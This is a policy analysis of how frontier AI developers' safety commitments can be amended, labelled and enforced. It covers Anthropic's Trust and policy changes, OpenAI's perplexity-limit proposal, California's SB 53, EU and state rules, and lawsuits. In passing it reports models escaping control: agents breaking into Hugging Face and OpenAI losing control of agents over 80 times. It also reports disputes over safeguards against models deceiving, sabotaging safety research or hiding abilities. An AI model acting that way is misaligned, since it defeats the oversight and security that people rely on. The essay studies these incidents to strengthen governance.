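An independent body can block an amendment only if the amendment requires its consent. Anthropic's Trust has considerable power over who sits on the board but much less over the policy.

The Trust has five members with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust holds a special class of shares, which in the original design let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Under the structure in Anthropic's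 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board but has no vote on other shareholder matters. The seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives it these roles in safety decisions:

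| Decision | Role of the Trust |
|---|---|
| Changing the policy | Anthropic consults it, but the board decides |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Receives the report after management has approved it; must get regular briefings (since version 3.2) |
| Approving a report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Must approve, as must the board |
| Ordering an outside review | Can require one, which may be public or private (since version 3.2) |
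| Choosing the reviewers | Must approve them (since version 3.2) |
| Judging whether a public report leaves out too much | Can make this finding alone, which triggers an outside review if the report covers highly capable models |
| Training or releasing a model | No direct role |

The powers added in April 2026 mainly help the Trust gather information. Reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete Risk Report, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If Anthropic's managers understated a danger, the Trust could now send the evidence to someone able to recognise the danger, but it could not then stop the company from releasing the model.

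The Trust also cannot veto a weaker policy. It could replace directors who had approved one, but only after their vote, and that would be a drastic step. Even its majority on the board may not guarantee control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the three directors elected by the Trust had opposed an amendment and the other three had supported it, he would have had the deciding vote on a change he had helped propose. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the sale, so the tie-breaking rule may have changed.

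thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, rather than for AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee gives this view some support. Its members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), and loops lists both among the directors elected by the Trust. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how others might dissolve it.

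Anthropic could give the Trust a veto by replacing "in consultation with" with "with the consent of" for any change that weakens a commitment. Managers would then need to persuade people who have no shares to protect. But the trustees could block a useful correction, and they might still defer to the managers who brief them. A milder option is for the Trust to publish its view of each change. It could do so in Anthropic's planned annual reports, the first of which, *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with a commentary from the Trust.

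### A list of every change, with its direction

Trustees and the public can't object to a change they don't notice. Zhu's proposed duty to list every material change would spare them from comparing two long documents. The list would be more useful if it also showed whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Anthropic's changelog shows how much its practice varies. Its entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, is a single line that calls it a "comprehensive rewrite", with a link to the company's reasons. The entry for version 3.4 lists five changes and explains them, but does not label their direction. With that column added, it might look like this:

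| Change in version 3.4 | Direction |
|---|---|
| AI progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | Weaker: the threshold is harder to reach |
| At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Weaker: fewer people can check them |
| A report may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Weaker: it can omit recent events |
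| Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions in a public report | Stronger, although the previous report already did so |
| Different outside reviewers may each read different parts of a report | Possibly weaker: nobody outside need see the whole |

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are good. For example, restricting access to sensitive details may protect them from thieves. The labels show only what happened to the obligation, so readers can see that at least three of the five changes reduced what the company had to do, which is hard to notice when reading the explanations one by one.

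Such a list is limited because the developer writes it. Anthropic calls the change to outside reviews a clarification, and a company could describe almost any edit that way. A stricter definition would count a change as weaker if it could delay a duty or reduce what it requires in any plausible case, whatever the company intended. The outside party that reviews Anthropic's compliance each year could also compare the old and new texts and report anything missing from the list.

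### Promises that start when rivals match them

A conditional promise suits a developer that would pause if others did but fears falling behind if it pauses alone. Anthropic's promise to delay when all its close rivals are careful has this form, but it requires "strong evidence" about companies that keep much of their work secret. Tying the condition to a number that every developer publishes would make it easier to check.

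On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a number in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), in The Vanguard USA, reports that he wanted developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

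Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability *Pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, and there are *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *Pᵢ*

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI tested its models on private company code that was not in their training data. The third column below converts each score into the model's average probability (geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

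| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

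The metric has advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it on the base model, before the later stages of training and long before release. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for such limits. Publishing the scores also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because it showed competitors how far its training had progressed.

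Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of the score, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near it could bring large leaps in ability.

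The most serious problem with a safety limit based only on perplexity is that models can improve after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Such a limit would have missed nearly all of that progress. A developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into the later stages. Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" allows for a second test, but the proposal would need to name it.

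Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Larkfield scores 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and Ostrey scores 0.90 with tokens that average five. Lower scores are better, so Larkfield appears to have the better model. Dividing each score by the token length and by ln 2 gives bits per byte, which are 0.29 for Larkfield and 0.26 for Ostrey, so Ostrey's model predicts the text better. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested using bits per byte, with new test data that all developers can share.

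Microsoft had already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it could do because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Suleyman supported OpenAI's openness and the search for better coordination, but publishing a score does not commit a developer to stop at a particular score. The Vanguard USA found no other developer described as agreeing to the proposal. thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, but acknowledged that securities law may make this difficult before Anthropic's quiet period ends on 14 December.

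Other critics question what the score means. Researchers at Google DeepMind note that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, nobody can say with confidence that 0.72 is safe and 0.70 is not. The limit would serve more as a common point for developers to stop and check than as a marker of where danger begins.

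Pachocki's post does not yet contain a scheduled commitment. He asked for an industry standard with "a first limit on development" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits*, 2026). Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that he did not name that limit or say when it should take effect. OpenAI has not promised to observe a limit if others do. To become a commitment, the proposal would need a figure, a named milestone, someone to check the scores, and a rule for when it starts.

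If a promise takes effect only when every rival joins, one careless rival can block it. Suppose Larkfield has four rivals, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of making the same promise. The chance that all four do so is 41 per cent. If Larkfield requires at least three, the chance rises to 82 per cent, but one competitor may then carry on training. Larkfield might tolerate that for six weeks but not for a year.

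### The cost of rigidity

These features can make a bad promise, such as Anthropic's early threshold for autonomous replication, as hard to drop as a good one. Under Anthropic's first policy, testers were also to use a fixed 1 per cent share of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. The company later found that such specific methods can become outdated. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid and asks instead for an argument that the risk is contained.

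The trouble in these cases came from specifying technical methods while the science was still changing. A developer can leave the test open but still specify who decides, by what date, and what happens if nobody decides by then. New research is much less likely to make a 30-day deadline obsolete than to make a particular exam for biologists obsolete.

Strict terms can also keep developers from signing. Suppose a strict clause would cut a developer's risk by 60 per cent but only one developer in five would accept it, while a loose clause would cut risk by 20 per cent and four in five would accept it. If all developers pose equal risks and signatories keep to their terms, the strict clause reduces total risk by 12 per cent and the loose clause by 16 per cent. But if half of the loose clause's signatories rewrite it before it falls due, it reduces total risk by only 8 per cent, and the strict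 clause is better. Whether strict terms are better therefore depends on how often loose promises lapse as well as how many companies sign.

### Redrafting a pause clause

Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is a suitable clause to redraft because it already specifies a situation and a consequence. The first column lists the clause's main phrases from version 3.4, including the definition of a "highly capable" model.

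| Current wording | Redraft | What the change buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" | "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold, or have not ruled this out within 30 days of a warning score" | Indecision no longer postpones the duty | Some pauses over harmless models |
| "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | "unless an outside evaluator finds that a named competitor has such a model, or will within six months" | Uncertainty about rivals leads to a delay, and Anthropic no longer judges its own lead | A possible lone pause in a close race; the evaluator also needs information about rivals |
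| "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | "a published argument that two outside reviewers, approved by the Trust, accept" | Managers no longer grade their own work | Qualified reviewers are scarce and may be slow or wrong |
| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | "We will not begin a larger training run or release a more capable model" | Employees can recognise a breach and report it | Some harmless work stops, while Anthropic can still improve existing models internally |
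| "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | "until the reviewers accept the argument. After 12 weeks the board may end the delay without this, if the Trust consents and we publish our reasons 14 days ahead" | A minimum length, and an exit with a price | Rivals know how long they have to catch up |
| No special rule on amendment | "Any change that weakens this clause, including this sentence, needs the Trust's consent and takes effect 90 days after publication" | Managers cannot escape by rewriting the text | A drafting mistake lasts at least 90 days |

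Suppose a model reaches the warning score on 1 March, and by 31 March Anthropic still cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold. The delay then begins on 31 March unless the evaluator has found a close rival. If the reviewers never accept the safety argument, the board can end the delay on 23 June, provided it published its reasons by 9 June and the Trust agreed. Managers who tried to change the clause on 1 March would have to wait until 30 May and would also need the Trust's consent, so they would gain little compared with having the board end the delay.

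The line on competitors would be the hardest for Anthropic to accept, because it restores the duty to pause under uncertainty that the company gave up in February 2026. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 suggests a short pause is possible, but 12 weeks is twice that minimum. If the drafters had to concede something, they could keep Anthropic's present wording on competitors and insist on the last two lines. The promise would then be harder for Anthropic to abandon in the situations it covered, though it would cover fewer of them.

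## Outside enforcement

Even a well-drafted clause needs someone outside the company who can act when managers ignore it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have given public authorities part of that role. Their laws mostly require a developer to follow its own safety framework, so their effect depends heavily on whether the developer is allowed to rewrite the framework first.

### California's Senate Bill 53

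The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

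A developer may therefore lawfully weaken a promise before it falls due. It must still cover all ten subjects, but the Act sets no minimum for what it must promise about them. The 30 days also seem to start when the change is made, so a company could work under a weaker text for weeks before the public saw it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect. Zhu notes that the Act doesn't define a material modification, and that a developer could explain why its framework changed without stating what changed.

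A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. In the keep-or-break calculation, even if detection was certain, the penalty had to reach $450 million before pausing became Larkfield's better choice. That would take 450 violations at the maximum penalty, and the Act doesn't explain how to count violations.

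The Act does more to help the state detect a breach. Employees who work on severe risks can report a breach to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and they stay confidential.

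### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under the Act came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against such models acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It said OpenAI seemed to have released the model without these safeguards.

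OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model.

Nathan Calvin of Encode did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. It was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking, where it had applied safeguards on the basis of doubt alone.

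The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over this release is known. If the state did sue, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence, because the Act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework.

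Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the Act's demands very low, because a company may change its plan as needed and only has to avoid violating it or lying about it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by publishing its narrower reading as an amendment before the release.

A similar dispute arose in July over the models that broke into Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, OpenAI's framework would class the unreleased model involved as Critical. OpenAI did not announce until 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The Act requires OpenAI to follow its rule on Critical models, but under that rule OpenAI decides which models are Critical. The state would have to show that the company had misapplied its own rule. Vague wording makes this harder to show, so a developer that fears penalties has a reason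 to write vaguely.

### A separate framework for the law

Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework written for the Californian Act. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in wording that Zhu finds almost identical to the statute's. The framework also contains the looser security-audit plans that Anthropic removed from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

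Anthropic's use of two documents is understandable. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise will promise less, and a separate document lets it keep more ambitious plans. But those plans may have no legal force. thezvi takes the two documents as evidence that Anthropic will submit one document to comply with the law and write another "for real".

It is debatable whether the Act also binds Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The California Legislature defined a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy fits that description. Anthropic could argue that the Act requires only one framework and that it has named the one it means. The ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would therefore risk violating the ban if it claimed to follow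 the policy while ignoring it, but it could still change the policy and announce the change.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. A signatory must keep a safety framework and add a changelog to each update, explaining how and why the text changed. It must give the updated text to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming it. Zhu points out that neither the Code nor the Californian Act requires developers to identify every changed commitment when they explain an update.

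Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had annual revenue of $4 billion, the largest fine would be $120 million, well below the $450 million needed to change its choice. Losing the European market would cost it $1 billion a year if a quarter of its sales were there.

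A signatory to the Code may weaken its framework, but only as far as the AI Act allows. The Act separately requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can find the new text inadequate. A European developer could still lawfully replace a strict promise with an adequate one. California's Attorney General lacks the AI Office's power to judge a framework's content.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act regulates how developers disclose changes to their frameworks but does not prevent them from weakening a promise. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could reveal breaches that a company had not reported.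 But if auditors compare the company's conduct only with the current version of its framework, a company that weakened the framework in time would pass.

### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI broke its framework.

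The older laws may fit the facts better than the AI safety act, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Most of the act's definitions involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the known break-ins caused none of these. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for incidents in which a model under training or evaluation could get past another company's security.

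The older laws also offer a stronger remedy than the newer Act, which provides only a fine for breaking a framework. Under the older laws, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI could not amend such an order the way it can amend its framework. The penalty under these laws is small, at $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times, so if each incident counted once, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant.

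Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

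Other states had already asked for something close to a pause. In a letter of 3 August published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it controlled them. They also told it to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter was a demand, not an order. OpenAI paused some training that month, but there is no public evidence that the letter was the reason.

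### False statements to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to ABC News. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement that mattered to investors, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over a later statement, investors generally must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

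Suppose Larkfield sells $20 billion of shares after falsely stating in its prospectus that it has paused training. If the shares fall 5 per cent when the truth comes out, buyers could claim about $1 billion. That is more than the $600 million a pause would have cost, so investor lawsuits could deter the lie even though California's penalty would not.

They would do much less to enforce the promise itself. If Larkfield sincerely intends to pause but changes its mind two years later, its original statement was not false. Larkfield can also warn in the prospectus that its safety policies may change. Courts often treat general claims, such as that a company takes safety seriously, as too vague for investors to rely on. Investors recover money only if the share price falls, and in the climate study, missed targets had no significant effect on share prices.

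Shareholders may not want a developer to keep a costly promise, since a secret breach could raise profits for years before anyone discovers it. Liability to investors helps the public most by giving a company's lawyers a reason to disclose bad news, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator working inside the company is another source of information. METR's review at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, tested how much such an evaluator can learn and publish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

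This access produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. METR compared Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that public models alone left room to doubt any recent acceleration, but that the data on unreleased models removed that doubt. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

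METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had already crossed its capability threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published the report on 5 November, and Anthropic declared five days later that it had met the threshold. The review may have led Anthropic to declare this sooner, but Anthropic also had its own data and was about to sell shares, so the timing doesn't show whether the review had any effect.

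METR had much less control over what it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used that right heavily. METR conceded that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

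That concern is reasonable, but it applies more to the evaluator's evidence than to its conclusions. A contract could let Anthropic remove technical details but forbid it to edit the evaluator's answer to a fixed question, such as whether the company had kept a stated commitment.

McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September, though he thought it showed why embedded evaluators are useful. METR had no power to stop anything. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which protects its independence, but it depends on the companies for access to their models. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back. thezvi attributes the limits on embedded evaluators' access partly to companies wanting to protect their intellectual property.

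### What Amodei wants Congress to require

A law could make that access compulsory. Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation in his essay of 30 November. The table compares each principle, as summarized in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), with the nearest existing arrangement.

| Principle | What a law would require | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
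| Risk assessment | Assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | California requires summaries when a company releases a model |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models | The EU can withdraw a model from its market |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Voluntary promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | Anthropic's own 14-day wait |
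| Pacing the frontier | No training or release beyond certain capability levels without matching safety | Developers' own pause provisions |

The last principle would do most to solve the amendment problem. If Congress or an agency set the thresholds, a developer could not raise them as its models came close to reaching them. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

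Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose one. thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that legislators can write requirements for a report that an unwilling company could not game. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

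Others object to giving the government such power at all. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, because nothing in the plan ensures that officials act well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his view that the leading companies would also write rules that only they could afford to follow. An agency could indeed extend the waiting period for poor reasons. But his objection about cost is weaker against the waiting period, because it would apply to models that advance the frontier, which few small companies build.

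The exhaust case suggests a different worry, that a regulator will not use a power whose consequences are too severe. Blocking one training run is a much smaller step than shutting down the car industry, so a threat to do it is more believable. That threat may become less believable as more of the economy depends on the company's next model.

The proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). President Trump had dismissed the September calls for a slowdown. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but Trump could still veto a bill.

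The Frontier Act, a narrower bill introduced in Congress in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That standard is high enough that a model could pass a developer's threshold long before meeting it. A draft by the same two representatives would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. California's Act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

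### The White House accord and competition law

The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document describes itself as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and that the companies promised "robust internal controls".

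Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the accord. But a company that falsely told customers or investors it was following the accord might face a claim for deception, which could give the accord some indirect force. The accord may also make certain practices normal. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry.

The accord does not authorize its signatories to pause together. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to limit what they produce can face criminal charges and may have to pay three times the damage they cause. Government encouragement does not by itself protect them.

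A safety motive is not a reliable defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that a short pause addressed a specific danger and that nothing less would work, but few company lawyers would want to test that argument with a multi-billion-dollar product at stake.

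The Justice Department's 1969 suit against the carmakers shows why the prohibition is worth keeping. If any agreement labelled a safety measure were exempt, AI developers could agree to delay expensive safeguards, or to divide the market under the label of a pause.

One developer may still announce a pause and another may follow, provided that they have not agreed to do so. Such separate decisions are enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where developers need an enforceable agreement, which competition law makes risky. Even a public offer to stop if rivals do could look like an invitation to collude. The common perplexity limit that Pachocki proposed would raise the same concern if developers negotiated the figure among themselves. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the limit in law, or by exempting from competition law supervised agreements that cover a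 named danger and end on a fixed date.
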